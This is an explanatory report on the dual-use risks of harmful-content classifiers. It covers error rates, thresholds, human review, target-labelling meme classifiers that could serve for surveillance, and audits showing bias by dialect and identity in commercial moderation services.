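# Dual-use risks of harmful-content classifiers: targeting, over-moderation and human review

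## How harmful-content classifiers work and how their errors fall on people

A harmful-content classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a post, image or message a score or label for a kind of harm, such as hate speech, threats or self-harm. Social media companies rely on these models because no staff could read everything users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Facebook and Instagram alone carried hundreds of billions of new items in that quarter. Governments, schools and AI companies run similar models on posts and private messages.

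Most people who build these classifiers want to protect someone, but the tools can still hurt the people they were meant to help, through error or deliberate use against them. Dual use is the capacity of a tool made for a beneficial purpose to serve a harmful one. For language research, *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) narrows the term to malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. Targeting means using flags to single out people or communities for action, whereas ordinary moderation decides about a single post. The usual safeguard against both error and misuse is human review, in which a person checks what the classifier has flagged.

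### From labelled examples to an action

Developers collect posts, have annotators label them under written guidelines, and train a model to predict the labels of new posts. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) traced how bias enters this process. Harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so a random sample contains few of them, and dataset builders often search for slurs and heated topics instead. A model trained on the resulting data can learn to treat a word as abuse whoever writes it, and so wrongly flag posts by members of the community the dataset was supposed to protect.

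The human labels used to test classifiers are also uncertain, because annotators often disagree. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each one hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. The annotators' agreement was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Any error rate for a hate-speech classifier therefore measures how often it differs from the majority label.

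The trained model gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, allows an unusually close view of this step. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the labels it applied to posts in 2025. Bluesky sends images to Hive AI, a commercial service that returns separate scores for about a hundred visual concepts, and a rule engine, Automod, turns some of those scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. A score of 0.95 triggers nothing. (The public code dates from April 2024 and Bluesky may have changed it since, but it reproduced 311 of the 336 labelling decisions that the auditors checked.)

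Hard cut-offs also let unsafe posts through. Singh and colleagues found 36 unsafe image posts that the system had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score was above 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive had returned high scores for concepts that Automod has no rule for.

The platform then acts on the label. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled as threats, covers self-harm posts with a warning and shows artistic nudity with a badge. Other systems rank a post lower, remove it, suspend the account or report the user to an authority. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

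An operator can set a different threshold for each action. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its higher threshold for referral. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A Korean legal column reports that survivors and families are now suing over the gap between the two thresholds (정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*). OpenAI has since disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison.

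### Where a person can sit

In the process described by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, human moderators review flagged posts that the system does not remove automatically. Many designs use two score thresholds. The system allows posts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a reviewer. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) picks the pair of thresholds that sends the fewest posts to review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Reviewers in such a design see only the uncertain cases, so they never see the harmless posts that the system wrongly scores above the upper threshold.

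Tonneau and colleagues instead favour having the model only rank posts while people make the decisions. About half of the hateful tweets in their sample fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a reviewer who starts at the top wastes relatively little time. But staffing limits how much reviewers can catch. In a simulation using the moderator numbers that the platform had reported, this approach prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages.

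A person can also review a moderation decision after it takes effect, when the user appeals. Bluesky has a label for drawn or animated sexual art, and the company says moderators mostly applied it when artists appealed automated labels that had misclassified their work. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. It covers only decisions that someone noticed, understood and had the means to contest.

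In audits, people review content even later. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its accuracy by having staff re-label samples of content it has already acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Such an audit can expose a failing system, but it doesn't help a person whose post was removed three months earlier unless someone also restores the post.

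Reviewers make mistakes in all of these positions, but formal models tend to leave those mistakes out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for instance, counts false positives only among items that the system accepts without human review, which in effect assumes that reviewers never wrongly confirm a flag. Evidence from Bluesky casts doubt on that assumption. Singh and colleagues judged 90.3% of posts with automated labels to be unsafe, compared with 75.5% of posts with labels applied mainly by people and 50.9% of posts labelled "rude". Part of the difference comes from the audit, because the auditors read replies without the surrounding thread, which the moderators may have seen. But "rude" is also harder to judge than "pornographic", and platforms leave the harder judgements to people. Reviewers may also favour the machine's answer because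 it is already on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable item that the classifier flags as harmful. Two different fractions describe how common false positives are, and people confuse them constantly:

- False positive rate = acceptable items flagged ÷ all acceptable items
- Precision = flagged items that really break the rule ÷ all flagged items

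Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, 10,000, break the rule. The classifier catches 90% of those, or 9,000 posts. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, or 19,800 posts. Its precision is therefore 9,000 ÷ 28,800, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the posts it flags are fine, even though its false positive rate is only 2%.

Precision is low mainly because harmful posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across eight languages. Replacing the 1% with this figure, and changing nothing else, lowers precision to about 12%. Raising the threshold would cut false flags but let more harmful posts through. False flags lead to over-moderation, the removal or restriction of content that the rule allows, while missed posts lead to under-moderation, which leaves up content that the rule forbids. On the real tweets, no threshold gave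 high precision while also catching a high share of the hate. Swearing and insults that the policy permitted were the main source of false flags, making up 38% of the highest-scoring tweets.

Setting a classifier's threshold means deciding which mistake matters more, a false positive or a missed item. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes how prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested research classifiers on material that police had already seized under reasonable suspicion. The prosecutors accepted false positive rates of 5% to 7% because missing an item seemed worse. That may be sensible for seized hard drives, but if the same setting were applied to everyone's posts, false positives would far outnumber correct flags.

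Large platforms report much better precision than 31%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To reach 90% in the worked example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Even at that precision, the number of wrongly removed items is large. Meta counted more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

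The overall precision of 91% also mostly reflects the high-volume categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Precision could therefore be much lower for hate speech or threats, where context matters most.

### Two groups and one reviewer

Suppose two groups each write 100,000 acceptable posts, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 2% for group A and 4% for group B. This difference in error rates is a demographic correlation, a statistical link between the classifier's output and the demographic group of the speaker or of the people shown in the content.

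| | Group A | Group B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags before review | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Left if the reviewer clears 80% in both groups | 400 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| Left if the reviewer clears 80% in A and 60% in B | 400 | 1,600 | 4 to 1 |

In this example, review reduces wrongful actions against both groups. Even in the bottom row, group B suffers 1,600 instead of 4,000. But a reviewer who is equally careful with both groups leaves the ratio between them unchanged, and one who understands group B's speech less well doubles it. To make the numbers equal, a reviewer who clears 80% of the false flags against group A would have to clear 90% of those against group B.

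Review could easily be uneven, because model accuracy and moderator staffing both differ by language. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor for non-European languages. They estimated that Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to reduce exposure to hate by a comparable amount.

A reviewer who handles one post at a time cannot see that one group's false positive rate is twice another's. To measure that gap, someone has to calculate each group's rate using a sample of acceptable posts that nobody flagged and a way to know who wrote them. A platform that audits only the posts it removed can calculate its precision but not these rates.

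### Judging people instead of posts

Even when a classifier rarely makes mistakes on a single post, it can be likely to wrongly flag a person who posts often. If p is the false positive rate and a person writes n acceptable posts, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided the errors are independent. For 500 posts, that chance is about 39% if p is 0.1% and about 63% if p is 0.2%.

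Those rates are illustrative. Meta's own count for the third quarter of 2025 was roughly 53 million wrong removals among hundreds of billions of items. That is under 0.03%, which would put the chance of at least one wrong removal in 500 items at around 12% or lower. But this estimate uses an average over all users and assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A classifier that misclassifies one post in a dialect, or one post about a war, will probably misclassify the next, so the same number of errors falls repeatedly on fewer people.

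Repeated false positives can get a user banned, because platforms count violations. On Instagram and Facebook, many violations add a strike to the account, strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of strikes (Oversight Board, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). The Oversight Board is the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. If a platform bans users after three strikes in a year, a user who writes 500 acceptable posts in that year has about a 1.4% chance of a wrongful ban when the false positive rate is 0.1%, and about an 8% chance when it is 0.2%. Doubling the error rate per post multiplies the risk of a wrongful ban by more than five, so a modest difference between groups in errors per post can lead to a large difference in wrongful bans.

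Meta can also disable an account after a single violation if it judges the violation egregious. It did so in the case before the Board, where an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but was troubled that it came so late. Meta reviewed the threatening posts only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. The case drew more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said that Meta had disabled their own accounts without a reason they could understand. Many wrote that they had been unable to appeal. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that some users cannot use appeals to correct mistakes. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But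 Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the line between a "severe" violation, which earns a strike, and an "egregious" one, which ends the account, is unclear.

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is misapplying a fair rule. Bluesky's self-harm label covers posts that promote self-harm, and few people would object to a warning on those. Singh and colleagues found the label on a cluster of posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. Any attentive reviewer could correct that error in seconds. Software faults produce the same failure on a larger scale. A bug in Discord's safety systems may have wrongly banned around 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*).

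Errors that affect some groups more than others are harder to catch because each one looks like an ordinary mistake on its own. Correcting them individually helps the people affected, but the classifier keeps making them at the same uneven rate. The remedy is to change the training examples and the threshold, or to hire reviewers who know the language.

A classifier can also accurately apply an unjust rule. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule, so it doesn't measure whether the rule is just. Suppose a government forbids praise of a peaceful minority movement and a classifier finds such praise with a precision of 100%. The classifier is flawless by every measure in the worked examples. A conscientious reviewer who compares each flagged post with the rule will confirm the flag, and so will the people who handle appeals and audits.

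Platforms already enforce rules that they did not write. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 27 million items that broke a country's law but not Meta's own standards, some of them automatically. Bluesky runs a separate moderation service for users in Turkey. Users cannot adjust the service, and Bluesky does not publicly define its labels. In 2025 the service issued 31 labels, 25 of which hid entire accounts. Some of the laws behind such restrictions are surely reasonable, but the totals do not show which. Singh and colleagues found signs of more human involvement in Bluesky's country services than in its automated labelling, so a person was probably there to check, but only whether the account fell under the order.

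## Harmful-meme classifiers and their authors' warnings about misuse

A meme is usually an image with a short text on top, and often neither is harmful without the other. A multimodal meme classifier judges the two together. Several research teams that build these classifiers have published warnings that others could misuse their work, and they repeatedly name human review as a safeguard.

### HarMeme and the meaning of "harmful"

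In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced HarMeme, a dataset of 3,544 real memes about COVID-19. They searched Google Images for phrases such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes", and added memes from public Instagram groups. Annotators marked each meme as very harmful (213 memes), partially harmful (1,036) or harmless (2,295). They also recorded whether each harmful meme targeted an individual, an organisation, a community or society as a whole.

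HarMeme's definition of harm is very wide. A hateful meme attacks someone over an attribute such as religion, gender or nationality, but a meme counts as harmful in HarMeme if it could damage anyone at all. The guidelines count mocking or ridiculing a person or an idea as harm. One meme labelled harmful compares American news channels to China and suggests that they practise censorship, although the researchers call it neither hateful nor offensive. A platform that removed everything that met this definition would remove a lot of ordinary satire.

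Even specialists needed practice to apply the definition. The 15 annotators were linguists and language-technology researchers, and in a trial on 200 memes their agreement score was only about 0.30, where 0 is chance level. After training, it rose to about 0.70. Annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each meme.

The best of the ten models the team tested got 81.4% of the test memes right when it only had to choose between harmful and harmless. Answering "harmless" every time would have scored 64.8%. A separate group of human experts scored 90.7%.

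### From a kind of target to a name

Much the same team then added 3,552 memes about US politics and built a model for the task, called MOMENTA (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). MOMENTA first extracts the text from the image. It then uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, to turn the image and the text each into a list of 512 numbers. Google's image-recognition service finds faces and objects in the picture and suggests labels for it, such as "Joe Biden" or "US election". MOMENTA merges the cropped faces and objects with the numbers for the image, and the labels with the numbers for the text. Because the picture matters more in some memes and the caption in others, it calculates a weight for the image and another for the text before combining them. One output gives the degree of harm and another the kind of target.

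MOMENTA correctly classified 83.8% of the COVID-19 memes and 89.8% of the political ones as harmful or harmless, compared with 90.7% and 94.4% for human experts. It identified the type of target in about 78% of harmful memes from each set, roughly ten percentage points below the experts.

*DISARM* (Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond categories such as "individual" and identifies who is being attacked. Its software picks out the names in the caption and recognises the faces in the picture. The classifier then predicts whether the meme attacks one possible target, such as Justin Trudeau or the Democratic Party.

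When every candidate had appeared in the training data, 74% of the references that DISARM flagged as attacks were real attacks. For people and groups that had never appeared there, this precision fell to 36%. Most of the drop comes from the make-up of the test sets, because harmful references made up 52% of the first set and only 17% of the second. DISARM's false positive rate, the share of harmless references it wrongly flagged, rose only from 19% to 24%. (The published figures for the first set are slightly inconsistent, but however they are read, the false positive rate changes much less than the precision.) The second set also contained only 16 real attacks, so the 36% is a rough estimate. Still, attacks on any one person make up much less than 17% of an ordinary feed, so most of what such a system flagged there would probably be harmless.

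These results are now dated, and researchers today start from general models that already handle images and text. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one roughly as a company might train a moderator. They started with a policy manual that lists types of attack and target groups, then had the model practice with those detailed labels, and only then added the yes-or-no question. The model writes an explanation before each answer.

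ExPO-HM's macro F1 was 81.1 on Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, 82.3 on MAMI, which covers misogyny, and 78.7 on PrideMM, which covers LGBTQ+ issues. (F1 is a score out of 100 that balances precision against the share of cases caught, and macro F1 averages it over the hateful and harmless classes.) *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 83.4, 83.1 and 80.3 on the same three sets for ProKDA, which learns background facts from Wikipedia before it learns to classify. The 2021 scores were similar, but they were measured on HarMeme, which has different memes, so the similarity doesn't mean that progress has stalled.

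### Why a target label is easier to abuse

DISARM takes a name as part of its input, so an official who wants to find people who mock the president could run it with the president's name alone. This would produce a list of memes that attack the president, which the official could use to list the accounts that posted them. A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" would mix those memes with everything from racist jokes to vaccine rumours, and someone would have to read through the results to find them.

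The training data would suit that purpose. Of the 1,706 harmful memes in the political set, 88% target an individual or an organisation, typically a well-known politician or party, and only 125 (about 7%) target a community. A model trained on this set therefore learns from far more examples of mockery of the powerful than of abuse of minorities.

Target labels also allow selective enforcement. An operator could remove attacks on one religious group and quietly ignore flagged attacks on another. If the classifier only labeled memes as harmful or harmless, the operator would need a second tool or a lot of reading to do this.

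Some labels reveal the speaker's own views. Mei and colleagues also used ExPO-HM to predict the stance of memes in PrideMM towards LGBTQ+ people, with an F1 of 68.4. The label a moderator could use to find hostile memes could also help a government that bans LGBTQ+ advocacy find supportive ones.

There is still a good case for target labels. Moderators need to know what kind of attack they are looking at, and an auditor cannot check whether a platform protects Muslims as well as it protects Christians without knowing whom the posts attack. Withholding such systems would also achieve less each year, because anyone can already download a fair part of the capability. DISARM's name-extraction and face-recognition tools came from public software libraries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no meme training, scored between 60 and 65 at naming the target group in the Hateful Memes data, compared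 with 77.2 for ExPO-HM, which is the same model after special training.

### How race, gender and famous faces enter the model

A hate detector needs some information about who is in the picture. The caption "time to go home" is harmless over a photograph of a tired office worker but may be hateful over a photograph of a woman in a headscarf. Facebook built its Hateful Memes Challenge (2020) around this difficulty. The company created more than 10,000 artificial memes, including "benign confounders", which are near-copies of hateful memes with the image or caption changed so that they are no longer hateful.

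The winning entrant, Zhu, gave the model extra information about the people shown. Pramanick and colleagues summarise the method as web entity detection, which identifies the people and things in an image, and face classification based on FairFace. FairFace is a collection of face photographs labelled for race, gender and age, which its makers intended for measuring and reducing bias. A meme classifier uses the same labels as evidence about whether a post is hateful.

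Race labels predicted by a face classifier can help a model recognise that a caption insults the group shown. But the model can also learn to raise the score for a certain predicted race whatever the caption says, and any mistake by the face classifier carries over into the decision. Because the labels are explicit, an auditor can change only the label and see whether the score changes.

Leaving the labels out does not solve the problem, because a model can learn the same association from the pixels. For example, Pramanick and colleagues examined their best HarMeme model with LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input drove a prediction. The model had called a harmless meme very harmful, partly because of Donald Trump's face. Many memes in the dataset showed Trump, and most of those were labeled "very harmful", so the model had learned to treat his face as a sign of harm. The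 search phrases probably contributed, since one of them named Trump.

In the MOMENTA paper, Pramanick and colleagues credit the system's close attention to Joe Biden's face for the fact that it correctly classified a meme as "very harmful" when a rival model did not. The two cases may well involve the same mechanism, with attention to the face helping when the meme is harmful and misleading the model when it isn't.

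Wrongly removing harmless memes is a greater concern when they refer to a community than when they refer to a politician. Among HarMeme's memes that target a community, the most distinctive words include "china", "chinese" and "wuhan", and a model could learn to treat these words as warning signs even in harmless posts by Chinese users. In the political set, Mexicans, Black people and Muslims were among the communities that memes attacked most often, but Sharma and colleagues found that references to these communities were harmful less often than references to the most-attacked politicians. A model that relied on a community's name could therefore flag many harmless memes.

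The Trump and Biden cases are single memes that the researchers chose to illustrate how the models behave, so they don't show how often such errors occur or give a false positive rate for any group. Researchers have compared false positive rates between groups for text classifiers, by dialect and by identity.

### One warning, copied and revised

In the HarMeme paper's ethics statement, Pramanick and colleagues warn researchers that someone with malicious intent could use the dataset to moderate memes unfairly, whether the bias concerns a demographic group or something else. They add that human moderation "would be required" to prevent this. The MOMENTA paper repeats the statement word for word. In the DISARM paper, Sharma and colleagues change the danger to "biased targeting of individuals/communities/organizations", which fits a system that identifies specific targets, and again call for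 human moderation. The three papers share several authors, so the warnings reflect one team's judgement.

The statement recommends human review but doesn't specify who the reviewers are, who employs them, what they see besides the meme, how much time they have or whether they can overrule the operator. These details would largely decide whether review works. The statement also prescribes review for both model errors and deliberate misuse. If a model flags a harmless joke because Trump is in the picture, a careful reviewer can clear it. But someone who downloads the data in order to moderate unfairly will also hire the reviewers and write their instructions. The team's only means of restricting such a user is a licence that limits the dataset to research.

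*MemeGuard* (2024), by Jha, Jain and colleagues, presents a system that writes a reply to a toxic meme instead of removing it. In an appendix, they warn that tools for intervening in hate speech could suppress free speech and target people or groups "based on personal or ideological agendas". They add that users may not understand why a platform removed their posts, and that vague definitions could silence controversial but lawful views. They propose a legal definition of hate speech, together with human intervention. A legal definition would restrain a platform or moderator with an agenda, but it would not protect against a government that writes its agenda into the law.

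In *MemeSense*, Adak, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about error. They warn of over-moderation, especially where a system misreads satire or a cultural reference, and want people to treat their tool as a supplement, not a "definitive arbiter". Yet some of their 15 categories of harm are as vague as "humor appropriateness" and "public decorum & privacy", which are among the more common labels in their data.

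In ExPO-HM, Mei and colleagues make the most concrete commitment, promising to release the trained model only to researchers who agree to use it for detecting and preventing hateful speech. Those terms would rule out someone who wants to generate hate, but an official who regards a minority's protest as hateful could sign them in good conscience. Because the code is public, a capable team could also train its own version without signing anything. Mei and colleagues come closest among these teams to recognising that the policy itself may be at fault. They write that human oversight "remains essential" and that the system's outputs depend critically on the underlying policy, so operators should review and adapt their guidelines for each culture.

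### Nobody tested the safeguard

None of these papers tests whether a reviewer who is shown a flagged meme corrects the classifier's mistakes. The HarMeme and MOMENTA papers come closest by comparing their models with human experts, who did better. But those experts labelled memes from scratch, without seeing a model's verdict that might have influenced them. They also had difficulty distinguishing degrees of harm. On the COVID-19 memes they chose the right one of three labels 86% of the time, but their macro F1, which gives the rare "very harmful" class equal weight, was only 65. Reviewers would also be short of time in practice. At HarMeme's pace of 8.5 minutes per meme, a reviewer would get through about 56 memes in an eight-hour day.

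Two of the teams could not have detected over-moderation, because they tested only on memes already labelled harmful. Jha and colleagues tested MemeGuard on 1,000 memes that earlier annotators had all marked as bullying. They also instructed the model as if every meme were harmful, with questions such as "What is the toxicity and hate that this meme is spreading?" For MemeSense, Adak and colleagues collected 785 memes, kept only the 484 that both annotators considered harmful, and added MemeGuard's bullying memes as a second test. They could therefore count the harmful memes that their system missed, which included 6 of the 51 without text. They could not count harmless memes that it wrongly flagged, although they warn about over-moderation.

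Both newer systems produce explanations, which might help a reviewer. Mei and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of ExPO-HM's explanations supported the model's decision, and the answer was yes in 100% of cases. The average helpfulness rating was 2.2 out of 4. But a false flag can also come with a coherent explanation, which might make a reviewer more likely to accept it. Xu and colleagues had three master's students rate ProKDA's explanations of hateful memes out of 5, and the averages were 3.67 for soundness and 4.06 for persuasiveness. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but explanations that are more persuasive than sound are a poor aid to a reviewer trying to catch errors. Neither team measured whether the explanations helped readers make better decisions.

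ExPO-HM is also highly confident when it is wrong. Mei and colleagues trained the model by rewarding confident correct answers and penalising confident wrong ones. They measured its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. On validation memes, entropy averaged 0.019 for correct decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. The researchers point to this clear gap, and they found that the training made stated confidence much more reliable on a smaller version of the model. But an entropy of 0.048 corresponds to roughly 99% confidence in a yes-or-no answer, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases for human review would probably send very few of these mistakes.

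### What language researchers do about misuse

Researchers in the field often name a risk and leave the safeguard to others. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology between April and June 2022. Of those who gave complete answers, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse, while others wrote ethics statements or restricted access to their data and models. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

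Respondents named censorship, surveillance and the oppression of marginalised groups among the harms. One respondent's working question was "How could a corporation or government use this to surveil people?" That is a better starting point than a general appeal to human moderation, because it is about harm the operator might cause.

Only 48 of the 256 people who began the survey finished it, and those interested in ethics were probably more likely to finish. Only three respondents worked in Asia and one in Africa, whereas HarMeme, MOMENTA, DISARM, MemeGuard and MemeSense all come wholly or largely from Indian institutions. The percentages therefore can't be taken to describe the people who build meme classifiers.

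Respondents mostly discussed misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and much less after publication. Kaffee and colleagues argue that harms are often easier to see once the data or model exists, and they propose a short checklist to prompt authors to consider harms at that stage. They designed it to fit into the ethics checklists that conferences already use, and authors can include their answers in the paper. A checklist could at least get authors to write down who would review flagged memes and what power the reviewers would have, though it cannot make the operator follow what they wrote.

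Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use may also exclude the case that matters most here, a state using DISARM to fine people for mocking its leader. They count "violence" as harm but set aside "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its regulations. On a literal reading, the fines would be a sanction. They also exclude unintended harms from biased models and data, so the definition would not cover a model that treats a face as a sign of harm.

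## Tests of bias by dialect and identity in hate-speech classifiers

The meme studies did not compare false positive rates between groups, but researchers have done so for text classifiers. The broadest test of commercial products is *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five moderation services that websites use to score their users' comments. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a free tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

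### Five services and four sets of posts

The auditors could not look inside the services, so they submitted posts that people had already labelled and compared the services' results with the labels. They used four public datasets, each with a roughly even mix of hateful and harmless posts. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, while HateXplain contains short, openly hateful posts. SBIC and the partly machine-written ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs.

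Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the share of hateful posts that the service missed, both in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
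| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / about 54 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

(For OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues print 33.2%, but the accuracy they report implies about 54%.)

Every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and all but Google's missed more than half of the hateful posts in ToxiGen. These posts are deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower. Some of the errors also come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, but most of the hateful posts still scored below the threshold. A customer could lower it, but the services other than Perspective offer little advice on where to set it. Google tells customers in its documentation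 not to depend on the scores for "reliability or accuracy".

Google's service did especially badly on ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Google may have made the service sensitive on purpose, for customers who have people check the flags, but they warn that automation bias could lead those reviewers to accept the flags anyway. The reviewers would also have to read almost every such post.

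For most groups, the audit reports how well each service ranked hateful posts above harmless ones, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. On Civil Comments, every service except Google's did worst on posts about LGBTQIA+ and Black people. OpenAI's service scored 72% and 73% on these, but 87% on posts about Latino people. On HateXplain, OpenAI's service did best on posts about LGBTQIA+ people, at 95%. The group with the worst results therefore depends on the set of posts as well as the service.

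### Changing one word

A fairer comparison keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group it mentions. Hartmann and colleagues did this with about 35,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at all five services tested, while terms for Latino people often lowered them. OpenAI's service was the least biased on this test.

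*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) reports a similar test of Perspective and several downloadable models, using 333 sentence templates and seven groups. Every model gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. On a second set of more realistic posts, Perspective caught 97% of the hateful posts about Black people but only 55% of those about disabled people. Its precision was 84% for posts about Black people and 98% for posts about disabled people, so a larger share of the posts it flagged about Black people were harmless.

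The likely cause is that neutral words for these groups mostly appear in hateful training examples. In HateXplain, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing these words as hate speech, and 97% of those containing words for Muslims. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the commercial services learned from a similar mix.

Hartmann and colleagues also examined about 2,000 errors by hand, using SHAP, a method that masks words in different combinations to estimate how much each contributed to the score. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives at four services and 6% at Perspective. Counter-speech, which criticises or opposes hateful statements, made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Among the hateful posts that the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and words like "lucky" and "brave" had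 often lowered the score.

Those percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech. Jin and colleagues come closer to measuring that by comparing harmless posts that express positive and negative emotions. Perspective correctly passed 95% of the positive posts and 83% of the negative ones, while HateBERT, an academic model, passed 91% and 32%. Someone who writes angrily about abuse of their own community is therefore more likely to have the post removed than someone who writes cheerfully.

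The audit's labels are also uncertain. The two auditors who read the errors thought 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives were hateful.

### Dialect and the people who label posts

Classifiers can also be biased by how a post is written, even if it mentions no group. Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among Black Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do.

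Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language matched that of mostly Black neighbourhoods (Black-aligned) or mostly white ones (white-aligned). One classifier labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive. Another labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. The gap was smaller for a third, which labelled 3.2% and 2.3% as harassment. Even the classifier trained on tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

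Nobody had checked whether the flagged tweets were abusive, so some of the gap in flag rates could reflect real differences in what people wrote. To test this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, using "bitch" and then the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which Black speakers often use innocuously. The gaps generally shrank, and a few reversed. The classifier with the widest gap labeled nearly every tweet with either word hateful or offensive, whoever wrote it. This still affects one group far more, because the n-word variant was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. But the two words can explain only about 3 of the 14 percentage points between the groups' overall flag rates, so the classifier must have been responding to other things as well.

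In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) calculated false positive rates by dialect. Their first classifier labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Their second, trained on a larger dataset, wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned English tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

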